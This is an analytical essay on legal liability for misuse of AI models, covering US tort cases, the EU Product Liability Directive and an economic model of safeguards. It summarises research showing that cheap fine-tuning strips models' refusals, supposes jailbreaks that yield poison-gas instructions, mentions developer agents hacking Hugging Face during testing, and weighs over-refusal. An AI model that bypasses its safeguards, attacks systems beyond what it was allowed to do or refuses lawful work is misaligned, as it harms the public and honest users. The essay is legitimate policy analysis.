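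*Cox v. Sony* was a harder case for the supplier. Cox, an internet provider, knew which accounts were the problem because record companies had sent it more than 160,000 notices about customers sharing pirated music. It cut off very few customers for piracy, and in 2019 a jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. In March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Cox, holding that a provider is liable for its customers' copyright infringement only if it intended them to infringe, as shown by encouraging infringement or offering a service tailored to it. Continuing to serve a known infringer was not enough. Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed with the result but thought the majority had narrowed the law needlessly.

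The standard is this high because someone who aids a wrong is liable for it almost as if they had committed it. Every large supplier knows that some of its customers are criminals. A hardware chain that sells a million crowbars has certainly sold one to a burglar. If knowing this counted as aiding burglary, the chain could avoid liability only by no longer selling crowbars or by questioning every customer.

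A chatbot differs importantly from Twitter, which passed on the Islamic State's messages, and Cox, which carried data, because it composes an answer to suit the person who asked. An employee who gave the gunman in Case A the same answers, knowing his purpose, would certainly have aided him. But the developer's employees typically know nothing about the exchange, and courts look for a human being who knew and wanted to help. A judge has already let investors argue that Meta "knew" what its advertising software had reviewed, but that does not come close to showing that Meta wanted its users to lose their money. According to Sharma, British Columbia pleads OpenAI's knowledge and intent "on information and belief", which means it hopes to find the evidence later.

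These three decisions are much less relevant to negligence and product-defect claims. In those claims, the plaintiff alleges that the defendant itself was careless or designed its product badly, and does not have to prove that the defendant shared the criminal's aims. Developers will still quote *Taamneh*'s remark about cutting off customers in negligence cases, and they are entitled to. But the remark concerned services that treated everyone alike, and the Court was not considering a claim about a company's own unsafe design.

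In Case B, the decisions would probably defeat any claim that the developer or the deployer had aided the fraud. Under the reasoning in *Cox*, such a claim might fail even if the deployer had kept serving the swindlers after a bank warned it about them. The savers would have to sue for negligence instead, where their purely financial loss is an obstacle, as it is in product liability.

### Businesses that build on the model

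A deployer that adapts a model also stands between its developer and the harm, but usually doesn't intend any harm. American product law has a rule for this situation. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), the maker of a component is liable for a finished product only if the component itself was defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it into the product and so helped make the product defective.

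Lawsuits over jaw implants show how much the rule can protect a supplier. Vitek coated its implants with Teflon, which broke up inside patients' jaws. Vitek went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont, which had made the Teflon. A federal appeals court ruled for DuPont in *In re Temporomandibular Joint Implants* (1996), because Teflon has many safe uses and DuPont had not designed the implants. The court reasoned that if suppliers had to study every use their customers made of a general-purpose material, they would need to become experts in all their customers' trades.

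A developer whose model is used in thousands of services will say the same. In Case B it would have a good argument, because the model was fit to write advertisements and only the deployer knew that it was serving fund managers. The rule helps developers less when a model gives out instructions for a nerve agent. If that is a defect, the model has it before leaving the developer, and it makes little difference whose service the model runs in. Developers also lose protection when they help design the service, for instance by sending engineers to help a large customer build it.

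Some deployers ask for weaker filters, and a developer may reasonably agree. A firm that tests hospitals' defences against hackers, for example, needs a model that will discuss hacking. New York's highest court considered a similar choice in *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999). A bus company had declined to buy an optional reversing alarm, and one of its buses backed into a driver. The court held that the manufacturer was not liable, because the buyer knew the equipment, could run its buses safely without the alarm and was best placed to judge whether it needed one. By that reasoning, a developer that relaxes a filter for a security firm should be protected from liability if it checks who is asking and why, but not if it offers the same setting to any paying customer.

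Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, can weaken or remove its safeguards even when no one intends it. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues (2023) removed the refusals of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. They also found that training on harmless examples weakened refusals, though less. A bank that fine-tunes a model to answer mortgage questions could therefore make it more willing to help a forger and never find out.

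Whoever can test the altered model should be responsible for doing so. The customer can always test it, and so can the developer if it runs the fine-tuning on its own servers. The developer also knows far better than most banks what to look for. The table shows how much control a developer keeps in each arrangement.

| What the developer can do after release | Model on its own servers | Model a customer has fine-tuned on those servers | Model that people have downloaded |
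|---|---|---|---|
| See how people use it | Yes, if it keeps records | Yes, if its contract allows | No |
| Cut off a dangerous user | Yes, though users can open new accounts | Yes, by closing the customer's access | No |
| Repair a weak safeguard | Yes, for everyone at once | Yes, but it may have to test each version again | Only in later releases |
| Enforce its terms of use | By refusing service | By refusing service | Only by suing, if it can find the user |

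### Releasing a model that anyone can alter

In Case C, the criminals removed the safeguards themselves. The publisher will rely on cases such as *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), also from New York's highest court. A factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastics machine to work faster, and the machine crushed a worker's hand. The court ruled for the manufacturer, holding that a manufacturer does not have to make safety features that are impossible to bypass, even if it knows that customers bypass them.

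Courts in many other states are stricter and ask whether the manufacturer could have foreseen the alteration. A publisher of open-weight models plainly can foresee that someone will remove a model's refusals. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) removed nearly all the refusals from one of Meta's models for less than $200, using a single graphics processor (*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*).

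The patient's family might therefore argue that the release itself was careless. The publisher knew that somebody would remove the model's refusals, so it should have asked before release what the model could do without them. If the model could break into hospital systems, publishing it was like leaving a loaded gun in a playground with a note asking children not to touch it. The criminals' attack does not break the chain of causation, because the risk of such an attack was what made the release careless.

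Publishers reply, reasonably, that open-weight models have real benefits. Hospitals can run them without sending patients' records to another company, and security researchers use them to find flaws before criminals do. Publishers also argue that one more model adds little danger if criminals can already download others that are just as capable. This argument is partly about causation, because if the gang would have done the same damage with a rival's model, it is hard to show that this publisher's model made any difference.

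Under that second argument, if five publishers release equally dangerous models, each can point to the other four, and nobody is responsible. A court may be unwilling to accept an excuse that clears every publisher at once. The argument is more convincing when a jury is deciding whether a publisher was careless, and can consider how much the release added to the danger at the time. The first publisher to release a new and dangerous ability then bears much more responsibility than the sixth.

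The answer also depends on whether the publisher checked how dangerous its model could be made. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how, before releasing its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned one of them to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The altered model did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had judged to be below its threshold for high risk. In biology, it was at most slightly more capable than other open-weight models. A publisher that can produce a test like this has a good defence to negligence, whereas testing a model only with its refusals in place doesn't show what criminals could do after removing them.

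The family would also need evidence of which model the gang had used, perhaps from the criminals' computers, because the publisher has no logs. They would probably sue the hospital as well if it had neglected its backups. The hospital's carelessness would seldom excuse the publisher, but the jury could divide the fault between the two.

### Blaming the machine

The criminals in Case C might have given their model only a general instruction, such as to find an organisation that would pay a ransom. If the model chose the hospital and worked out how to get in, each company involved could try to blame the model, which has no money and cannot go to court.

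California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule therefore applies to the deployer that removed a filter and the bank that fine-tuned a model, as well as to the developer. If Californian law applies in the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI could not escape liability by arguing that ChatGPT autonomously offered advice on avoiding moderation.

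The law does little else for victims of misuse. It creates no new claim, and it expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. A developer sued by the families in Case A would have little reason to blame the chatbot, because it could argue that the gunman was at fault.

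## How European law answers the question

A developer gains much less by blaming the criminal in the European Union than in California, where a jury can assign the criminal a share of some damages. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for the harm their defective products cause, however careful they were. Under Article 13, a court may not reduce that liability on the ground that someone else's act also contributed to the harm. The victim can therefore collect the full sum from the developer, which may then try to recover a share from the criminal.

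The old 1985 directive contained the same rule. But the rule applies only if the product was defective and the defect helped to cause the harm, so European disputes over misuse will depend mostly on what "defective" means.

A directive requires the 27 EU member states to pass national laws with the same content. Its articles bind those states, while its recitals, the numbered explanations at the start, only help judges interpret the articles. The two passages most relevant to misuse are both recitals, so they do not bind the member states.

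The new rules cover products that companies first supply in the EU after 8 December 2026. The 2024 wording was "after 9 December", which would have left a product launched on the 9th under neither the old law nor the new one. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed that gap in May.

### Software, but not information

Article 4 defines software as a product. Recital 13 adds that this applies whether customers install the software or use it over the internet, and that providers of AI systems are manufacturers. A hosted chatbot is therefore a product in Europe, though American judges classify such chatbots in different ways.

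It is a little less certain that a file of model parameters counts as a product. Recital 13 of the Product Liability Directive mentions AI systems but not models, and the AI Act, the EU's main statute on AI, distinguishes a model from the system built around it. The recital also excludes "the mere source code of software". The publisher of an open-weight model could argue that it has released something similar, a set of numbers that does nothing until somebody else runs it. The argument looks weak because people download model parameters to run them, whereas programmers read source code to learn how a program works.

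The same recital states that information is not a product, and gives media files and e-books as examples. The EU's Court of Justice had already ruled the same way on newspapers. In *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), an Austrian paper had mistakenly advised readers to treat rheumatic pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader left it on for about three hours and had a toxic reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, much as Sneed had held for the mushroom guide.

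The developer in Case A will argue that the gunman, like the newspaper's reader, acted on information. The families can answer that a newspaper prints the same advice for everybody, while a chatbot composes an answer for one person and can refuse to give it. The families would probably overcome the developer's objection, since nothing in recital 13 suggests that software stops being a product when its output is text. But European judges will face the same difficulty as Judge Conway in *Garcia*, because a plaintiff can blame almost any bad answer on a bad filter. Case C avoids this problem because running the software caused the hospital break-in, and recital 13 refers to damage that software causes "through its execution".

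The European exemption for hosts, which the Munich court refused to Google, is unlikely to help the developer.

### Who can claim, and for what

Under Article 5, any individual who suffers a kind of damage the law covers may claim, whether or not they bought the product. A victim's heirs, and insurers that have taken over a victim's rights, may also claim. Companies may not claim for their own losses.

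Article 6 lists the damage that counts:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work;
- loss of data that the owner does not use for work.

The list leaves out purely financial loss and damage to reputation, so neither the savers in Case B nor the publisher in the Munich case could use the Directive. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise says that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand must pay for harm to people even if it was not at fault, but not for purely financial loss. A saver who became clinically depressed could in principle claim for therapy and missed wages, but not for the lost savings, because that loss caused the illness rather than resulting from it.

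In Case A, the families and the wounded can claim, and so can a shopper who escaped unhurt but later developed a diagnosed trauma disorder. In Case C, the dead patient's family can claim, as can patients whose health worsened because the hospital cancelled their operations. The hospital cannot claim, because it is not a human being and its records are professional data.

Anyone outside the list can still rely on the ordinary law of their own country, which varies considerably between countries. French law requires a person at fault to pay for any resulting damage, including financial loss. German law allows compensation for purely financial loss only in special situations, such as when someone breaches a statute meant to protect the victim.

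A developer's terms of use cannot limit these rights, and Article 15 also stops governments from capping or excluding liability. A European government therefore could not give certified developers the immunity that Ball proposes, at least not from claims by people whom a defective model has injured.

### The safety people may expect

A product is defective under Article 7 if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that EU or national law requires. Judges ask what the public at large may expect, so the gunman's own expectations do not matter in Case A.

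The European test resembles California's consumer expectations test. Victims do not have to name a reasonable alternative design, although they would be wise to offer one. Under Article 7(3), a product is not defective just because a better one exists, so a developer is not liable merely because a competitor's filter stops more attacks.

Judges must consider all the circumstances, including how the company presents the product, how it can foresee people using it, and which safety requirements apply. A developer that advertises its refusals raises expectations of safety. It cannot avoid liability just by warning people that refusals sometimes fail, because under recital 31 a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Article 7 is stricter about products whose whole purpose is to prevent damage, such as smoke alarms, because a court must weigh any failure to prevent it. That rule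 would probably cover a separate safety filter sold for other firms' chatbots.

### A bypassed safeguard

Suppose a man uses a well-known trick to get past a chatbot's refusals, learns how to make a poison gas and injures 30 commuters.

Under recital 55 of the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer remains fully liable when a third party exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability that made the product less safe than the public is entitled to expect. Hacking is usually a crime, so the drafters plainly thought that a product could be defective because of what criminals might do with it. Tricking a model into answering a request it would normally refuse looks much like exploiting a vulnerability. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems also list inputs designed to make a model err among the attacks that cybersecurity measures should address.

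The developer would start from recital 46, which limits foreseeable use beyond a product's intended and ordinary uses to what could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Recital 31 extends foreseeable use only to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", and its examples are inattentive machine operators and children. Making poison gas is neither lawful nor reasonable. On this reading, nobody is entitled to expect a product to be safe when a poisoner uses it, so the model is not defective. Recital 55 would then be irrelevant, because it applies only to products that are already defective. The developer could add that hackers normally attack somebody else's device, such as a stranger's smart lock, whereas the poisoner was the developer's own customer.

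The commuters have the better argument when the developer built the safeguard to stop this kind of misuse. A burglar alarm that any burglar can switch off is defective, even though burglary is unlawful. Foreseeable use is only one item on Article 7's open list of factors, and a recital cannot narrow the article it explains. Recital 46 also describes foreseeable use in a different context, when explaining when a judge may presume a defect after an obvious malfunction.

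The developer's reading works better for a kitchen knife, because nobody expects a knife to prevent a murder. Shipping a model without any refusals probably wouldn't protect its developer from liability, because people are used to chatbots that refuse to help with poison gas.

Even if the commuters are right about the law, one successful attack does not prove a defect. People cannot expect a filter to stop every attack, any more than they can expect a lock to be impossible to pick. A trick that has circulated online for months is much better evidence of a defect than one that took an expert 1,000 hours to find.

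In Case A the gunman did not bypass any safeguards, so the comparison with a vulnerability is weaker. The families could try to use recital 46 in their favour, because asking when a shopping centre is crowded is lawful and entirely predictable. But each answer was also harmless on its own. To show the danger, the families must rely on the whole conversation, which was preparation for murder. They would have to persuade the court that the public expects a chatbot to recognise such preparation.

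### The AI Act as a measure of safety

The AI Act may settle the question for the worst kinds of misuse. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them against attack, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and secure the models. The Act's recitals include intentional misuse among the risks that deserve attention. A voluntary code of practice approved by the European Commission names four specific risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

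If these duties count as product safety requirements, they could help victims in two ways. A judge would have to consider them under Article 7 of the Directive. Under Article 10, the court would presume that the model was defective if the victim showed that the developer had broken a mandatory requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. The phrase about lawful behaviour would then matter much less, because EU law would itself require protection against criminals.

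Developers can reasonably reply that product safety rules usually fix how safe a product must be, such as the voltage a cable's insulation must withstand, while Article 55 mostly requires the company to follow a process. A developer could follow that process and still have a weak filter, or neglect it and still release a safe model. Article 55 also concerns systemic risks, which are large in scale, so it may not be meant to protect one particular patient.

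A court could avoid much of this dispute by treating the duties as evidence, since Article 7's list is open. The presumption of a defect is more doubtful. It is most likely to apply if the developer skipped a test for the exact harm that followed, such as a test of hacking ability in Case C, and the model was capable enough to fall under Article 55. In Case A it would probably fail, because a shooting that one man planned with ordinary facts is unlikely to count as a systemic risk.

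Meeting the AI Act's requirements does not protect a developer from liability. Article 11 of the Directive excuses a manufacturer only if obeying the law made the product defective.

In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute says the Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce these duties, including by fines, since 2 August 2026. If the office made a developer restrict or withdraw a model, a judge in a later damages case would have to take that into account, but under recital 34 the office's action would not by itself create a presumption that the model was defective.

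### Getting at the evidence

Many European countries give plaintiffs less access to a company's internal documents than American courts do. Under Article 9, a victim who presents a plausible case can have the court order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as necessary and proportionate. The developer may even have to compile new documents, such as a count of how often its monitoring flagged similar conversations. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Belgium's government accepts the duty goes beyond existing Belgian procedure. If a developer fails to disclose evidence it is required to, the court presumes that the product was defective.

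Article 10 also helps a victim who faces excessive difficulty in proving that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, particularly because the technology is complex. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example. Such a victim needs to show only that the defect or the causal link is likely, and the developer may try to disprove it. The families in Case A could use this rule to show that a filter that raised no alert was defective. It would help them less in showing what the gunman would have done without the chatbot, which is hard to know for reasons that have little to do with machine learning. It would not help at all if better safeguards stopped only a minority of such gunmen.

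Courts must also presume causation when the damage is typical of the defect. This presumption might eventually help the patient's family in Case C, once judges have seen several hospitals attacked with the same kind of model. The family's more basic difficulty for now is that the publisher has no logs to disclose.

### Later defects and older models

Under Article 11, a manufacturer is normally not liable if the defect probably arose after the manufacturer put the product on the market. A carmaker, for example, is not liable for brakes that a garage later ruined. But this defence is not available if the defect comes from software, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, and the manufacturer still controls the product, which includes being able to supply updates.

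A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers is therefore liable for harm that results from weakening a filter six months after launch. It is probably also liable if it failed to fix the filter after a new way to bypass it became widely known. Victims would avoid the timing problem that the AI LEAD Act creates, but the product must still have been defective. If employees in Case A read the conversation and decided not to call the police, the software worked properly, and the families would have to sue under national negligence law.

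Developers can also raise the development risk defence, which argues that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced knowledge available anywhere. It might succeed if the misuse relied on an entirely new type of attack, but not if the alleged defect is the general fact that users can talk models out of their refusals, which researchers have documented for years. Member states have some freedom to drop the defence. In June 2026, the legal blog Inside Privacy listed nine states, including Germany and the Netherlands, that had chosen to keep it, sometimes with exceptions, while Finland's draft law left it out.

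Under the Directive, a developer is not liable for a model it never put on the EU market or into service there. The Directive may therefore not cover harm that a model does during testing, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

Models released before 9 December 2026 stay under the 1985 directive, which did not mention software and left lawyers arguing over whether it was a product. An update can bring an older model under the new law if it is a "substantial modification", because the model counts as a new product from the date of the update. Unless product safety rules set another threshold, the update must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's original risk assessment did not foresee, and it must create or increase a danger.

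A patch that closed a loophole would not qualify, but an update that let an old chatbot break into computers probably would, unless the developer had foreseen the change. Oddly, this exception means that a developer that planned a dangerous upgrade from the start could remain under the older, more lenient law.

Victims have another argument for applying the new law to chatbots released before the law's start date. EU product rules generally apply to each unit separately, so a car built in 2027 falls under the new law even if its design dates from 2024. A victim could argue that a developer likewise supplies an old chatbot anew to each new customer. This argument is plausible for software that people download, but less so for a single service that everybody shares.

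### Models inside other products

A deployer often uses the developer's model over the internet without holding a copy. The model can still be a component under the Directive. Although Recital 17 excludes services "as such", a component can be intangible, and the definition includes a digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions. The advertising tool in Case B cannot write without the model, so the model is almost certainly a component, either as software in the cloud or as a service of this kind.

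The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive applies only when somebody suffers more than a financial loss. Suppose a deployer builds a chemistry tutor on another company's model, and the tutor explains to a user how to gas his neighbours. If the model's refusals were defective and made the tutor defective too, the injured neighbours could sue either company for the full amount under Articles 8 and 12. Whichever company paid could then seek a contribution from the other.

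The developer would not be liable if the defect came from the tutor's design or from the deployer's instructions to the developer, such as a request to switch off the chemistry filter.

Many developers are based outside the EU. Article 8 also lets victims sue the importer or the developer's authorised representative in the EU. The AI Act requires most foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint such a representative, who would probably be liable under this rule.

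### Open-weight models under the Directive

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and supplies it as a business becomes its manufacturer. A firm that removes the refusals from an open-weight model and sells the result would be liable as its manufacturer if the change counts as substantial. The criminals in Case C are liable regardless of this rule, but the patient's family is unlikely to collect damages from them.

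The publisher in Case C will argue that the defect arose when the criminals removed the refusals. It cannot update downloaded copies, so it probably no longer controls them and keeps the later-defect defence that the owner of a hosted chatbot loses. The family can answer that the model was already defective at release because its refusals were so easy to remove. They would then have to show that the public is entitled to expect refusals that survive tampering, which would be difficult if no comparable model had them. They would also have to sue within the time limit, which is normally ten years after the publisher put the model on the market, even if copies are still circulating.

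Article 2 of the Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that posts a model for other researchers should therefore be exempt, but a company that gives a model away to attract customers to its paid services probably is not, because under the Directive a supply can be commercial even if it is free of charge.

Many open-weight models may not count as open-source software. Recital 14 describes such software as having source code that is openly shared and that anyone may freely use, modify and redistribute, but some publishers forbid certain uses of their models or keep the training code private. If a business builds an exempt model into its own product, the business, not the model's developer, is liable for the model's defects.

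### How many countries have acted

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive's rules into their own law. Three had done so when Reed Smith counted in late summer.

| Position in late summer 2026 | States |
|---|---|
| New law adopted (3) | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared (12) | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
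| First steps only (7) | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress (5) | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany has since become at least the fourth. Digitalhandwerk.rocks' *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that the German parliament passed the law on 8 October and the official gazette published it on 27 October, while Austria still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December. The technology site ifun.de's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) calls the German law the country's first comprehensive overhaul of product liability since 1989 and predicts that courts will have to settle when a software fault justifies damages.

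The delays matter because a victim cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. Where a country has not passed the new law in time, judges must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and a victim who loses because of the delay may be able to sue the state. After 8 December, the families in Case A would have a stronger claim if the shooting happened in Munich than in a country that had not passed the new law.

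The national laws will also differ slightly. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording for the "excessive difficulties" that trigger a presumption. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that such differences could encourage forum shopping, in which plaintiffs choose the country whose law suits them best.

### The abandoned AI Liability Directive

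The savers in Case B would have to rely on national laws that require fault. In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make such claims easier. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive, as Stanciuc recounts.

The proposal would have helped victims prove their claims in two ways, while still making liability depend on fault. A court could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications, and could have presumed a breach of duty if they refused. Once a victim had established fault, the court could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that this fault caused what the AI system did or failed to do. For instance, a rejected job applicant who proved that a company had broken the AI Act's rules on training data might not have had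 to show how the bad data led to the rejection.

That presumption would have done little to help most victims of misuse. They would still have had to prove that the system's output led to the harm, even though another person's crime came between the two. The proposal's recitals also exclude cases in which an AI system only gave information or advice and a person then decided to act, because the drafters reasoned that causation is no harder to prove there than in cases without AI. Case A closely resembles the excluded cases.

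The savers in Case B might have welcomed a law that covered financial loss wherever national law did. But their main difficulty is proving that the developer was wrong to serve customers who looked honest, and the presumption about causation would not have helped them do that. The proposal might have been most useful in Case C, where the software itself did the damage. If the patient's family had proved that the publisher carelessly skipped a safety test, they could have asked the court to presume that the skipped test explained what the model did.

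### The October 2026 debate

The European Parliament debated new liability rules on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats, called the directive's withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring it back, according to Stanciuc. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covered the testing and development of AI. She argued that when a phone charger explodes in someone's house, people call it dangerous junk and hold the manufacturer liable. Supporters of a liability act could also cite Altman's suggestion after the Hugging Face attack.

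Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who led Parliament's work on amending the AI Act, replied that the Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. She accused the Socialists and Greens of living on "a completely different planet". Jahangir noted that Henna Virkkunen, who heads the Commission's technology work, had repeatedly said at a summit in Dublin earlier that month that the Act was enough to deal with autonomous agents.

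The centre-right's argument is reasonable about prevention. The AI Office has only just received its enforcement powers, and some of the Act's rules do not apply yet, so it is early to call the Act a failure. But fines do not compensate victims, and the Act gives injured people no claim for damages.

The Product Liability Directive already covers exploding phone chargers and now covers software too, so Van Sparrentak's charger is a poor example of why a new law is needed. The stronger argument for one is that the Directive leaves out some kinds of harm. Uuk told Jahangir that several members of Parliament, including the centre-right German Axel Voss, see gaps in the protection of people and European businesses when large AI companies run harmful experiments. A company that a developer's agents hacked during a test would have no claim under the Directive, both because it is a company and because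 the developer may never have put the model on the market.

Bringing back the 2022 text would only partly fill those gaps. It would help a hacked company with evidence, but the company would still have to prove fault under national law. To make developers pay regardless of fault for harm during testing, as they do for defective products, Parliament would need a different law, closer to the one van Sparrentak described.

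## How each rule changes what a developer spends on safeguards

Liability can push developers both to prevent misuse and to turn away honest users. We can compare these effects under different rules with a simple economic model of accidents. The main example below uses invented numbers, so it cannot establish which rule a legislature should adopt, but it does show what is needed for each rule to work well.

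### A model of care

The economist Steven Shavell sets out the standard version in *Liability for Accidents* (2005). A company spends *x* on care, and the more it spends, the less likely an accident becomes. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident and *h* the harm it does, society wants the smallest possible total of

*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*

Suppose a factory can spend $10,000 on a guard that lowers the chance of a $1 million accident from 3% to 1%. Expected harm falls from $30,000 to $10,000, so the guard is worth buying. A second $10,000 guard that lowered the chance to 0.5% would save only another $5,000, so the factory should not buy it.

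Under strict liability, the factory pays for every accident, so its costs match society's and it buys one guard. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the court requires. If the court requires one guard, the factory buys one, because the guard costs $10,000 and the factory would otherwise expect to pay $30,000 in damages. Both rules therefore produce the right amount of care, a result that Shavell credits to the economist John Brown.

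AI adds a third cost, because stricter safeguards can make a model refuse lawful requests. Let *H*(*x*) be the expected harm from misuse and *C*(*x*) the value of the lawful use lost to over-refusal. Society now wants the smallest total of

*x* + *H*(*x*) + *C*(*x*)

The developer pays *x* in full, but perhaps only part of the rest. Let *s* be the share of the harm that it pays for, and *b* the share of the lost use that it feels, for instance through cancelled subscriptions. A developer that cares only about money will look for the smallest total of

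*x* + *sH*(*x*) + *bC*(*x*)

Liability rules work mainly by changing *s*. They have little effect on *b*, because people rarely have grounds to sue over a refusal. A low *b* creates the danger of collateral censorship.

### Four levels of safeguards

Suppose a developer can choose no safeguards, a basic filter, a strong filter with monitoring, or a lockdown in which the model refuses anything close to a dangerous subject. The yearly costs, in millions of dollars, are as follows.

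| Level | Spending *x* | Expected harm *H* | Lawful use lost *C* | Total for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Basic | 5 | 50 | 5 | 60 |
| Strong | 15 | 25 | 15 | 55 |
| Lockdown | 20 | 10 | 60 | 90 |

Strong safeguards are best for society. Lockdown would prevent another $15 million of harm, but it would cost $5 million more to run and deprive honest users of another $45 million worth of use. The next table shows the developer's own costs under six rules, in millions of dollars, if *b* is 0.2, meaning the developer loses 20 cents for every dollar of lawful use lost.

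| Rule | None | Basic | Strong | Lockdown | Developer's choice | Total for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity (*s* = 0) | 0 | 6 | 18 | 32 | None | 100 |
| Full strict liability (*s* = 1) | 100 | 56 | 43 | 42 | Lockdown | 90 |
| Strict liability for half the harm (*s* = 0.5) | 50 | 31 | 30.5 | 37 | Strong | 55 |
| Strict liability, but the developer can pay only a tenth (*s* = 0.1) | 10 | 11 | 20.5 | 33 | None | 100 |
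| Negligence, with strong safeguards as due care | 100 | 56 | 18 | 32 | Strong | 55 |
| Strict liability with a safe harbour at basic | 100 | 6 | 18 | 32 | Basic | 60 |

Under immunity, the developer has no safeguards, because they would cost it money and save it nothing. Under full strict liability, it chooses lockdown. Compared with strong safeguards, lockdown saves the developer $15 million in damages but costs it $5 million in extra spending and $9 million in lost business, which leaves it $1 million better off. Honest users lose $45 million from the same change, and society ends up only slightly better off than under immunity.

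Under full strict liability, the developer only narrowly prefers lockdown to strong safeguards, at 42 against 43. It would choose strong safeguards if it felt 23% of the lost use instead of 20%. The argument that strict liability causes too many refusals therefore depends on *b*, which probably varies a good deal between products. A firm paying for a coding assistant will soon switch if the assistant keeps refusing to work, while someone using a free chatbot may stay despite the refusals.

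### Paying for part of the harm

In the example, the developer chooses strong safeguards if it pays for between 48% and about 93% of the harm, which gives lawmakers a fairly wide range to aim for. It chooses basic safeguards if it pays for between 12% and 48%, and none if it pays for less than 12%.

Hua and Spier (2024), in *Holding Platforms Liable*, reach a similar conclusion about online platforms. In their model, a platform connects users with firms, some of them harmful, and can spend money on finding and blocking the harmful ones. If those firms could pay for all the harm they did, the platform would not need to pay. If they cannot, the platform should pay for some of the remaining harm, but perhaps not all of it. The platform does not bear all of the firms' losses when it blocks them, so full liability might lead it to spend too much on blocking.

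A platform that expects to pay damages can also raise its prices. Hua and Spier find that higher prices drive harmful firms away only if those firms are willing to pay less for access than safe firms are. Swindlers who hope to steal millions will probably pay more than an honest fund manager. A higher subscription price therefore wouldn't keep them out in Case B, and somebody would have to check the customers.

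If developers pay for only half the harm, victims may never recover the other half. The rule can also produce weak safeguards if lawmakers misjudge *b*. If the developer felt all of the lost use, full strict liability would give it the same totals as society, and it would choose strong safeguards. Liability for half the harm would give totals of 50, 35, 42.5 and 85, and it would choose basic safeguards. Reduced liability meant to protect chatbot users from refusals could therefore weaken the safeguards on a product sold to businesses.

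### Developers that cannot pay

A developer also pays a smaller share of the harm if it is judgment-proof, meaning that it lacks the assets to pay full damages. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986), an early formal account, describes someone with $30,000 who treats a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000. In the example, a developer that can pay only a tenth of the harm chooses no safeguards, just as it would under immunity.

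*s* also falls when victims cannot prove whose model the criminals used. If only one victim in ten can trace the harm to its source, a developer rich enough to pay in full expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm. For such cases Shavell suggests dividing the damages by the probability that the injurer has to pay, so the developer would pay each successful victim ten times the harm. That works only if the developer can afford the larger damages. Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses to try to address harms too large for the developer to pay.

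Shavell shows that when an injurer can't pay for all the harm it causes, negligence gives it more reason to take care than strict liability does. Due care removes liability altogether under negligence, but more care only makes a payment less likely under strict liability. If a developer can pay 30% of the harm, its costs at the four levels of safeguards, starting from none, are 30, 21, 25.5 and 35 under strict liability, so it stops at basic. Under negligence they are 30, 21, 18 and 32, so it chooses strong. But a developer that can pay only 10% faces costs of 10, 11, 18 and 32 under negligence, and again does nothing.

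### Setting the standard

Negligence works well in the example because the court has already weighed the refusals, so the developer only has to do what the court requires, even if it doesn't care about honest users. But the court must know how well each safeguard works and what it costs, while under strict liability it has to measure only the harm. Economists usually count this lighter burden as an advantage of strict liability. Over-refusal makes the advantage much smaller, because lawmakers who want to set *s* at the right level must also estimate the lost use.

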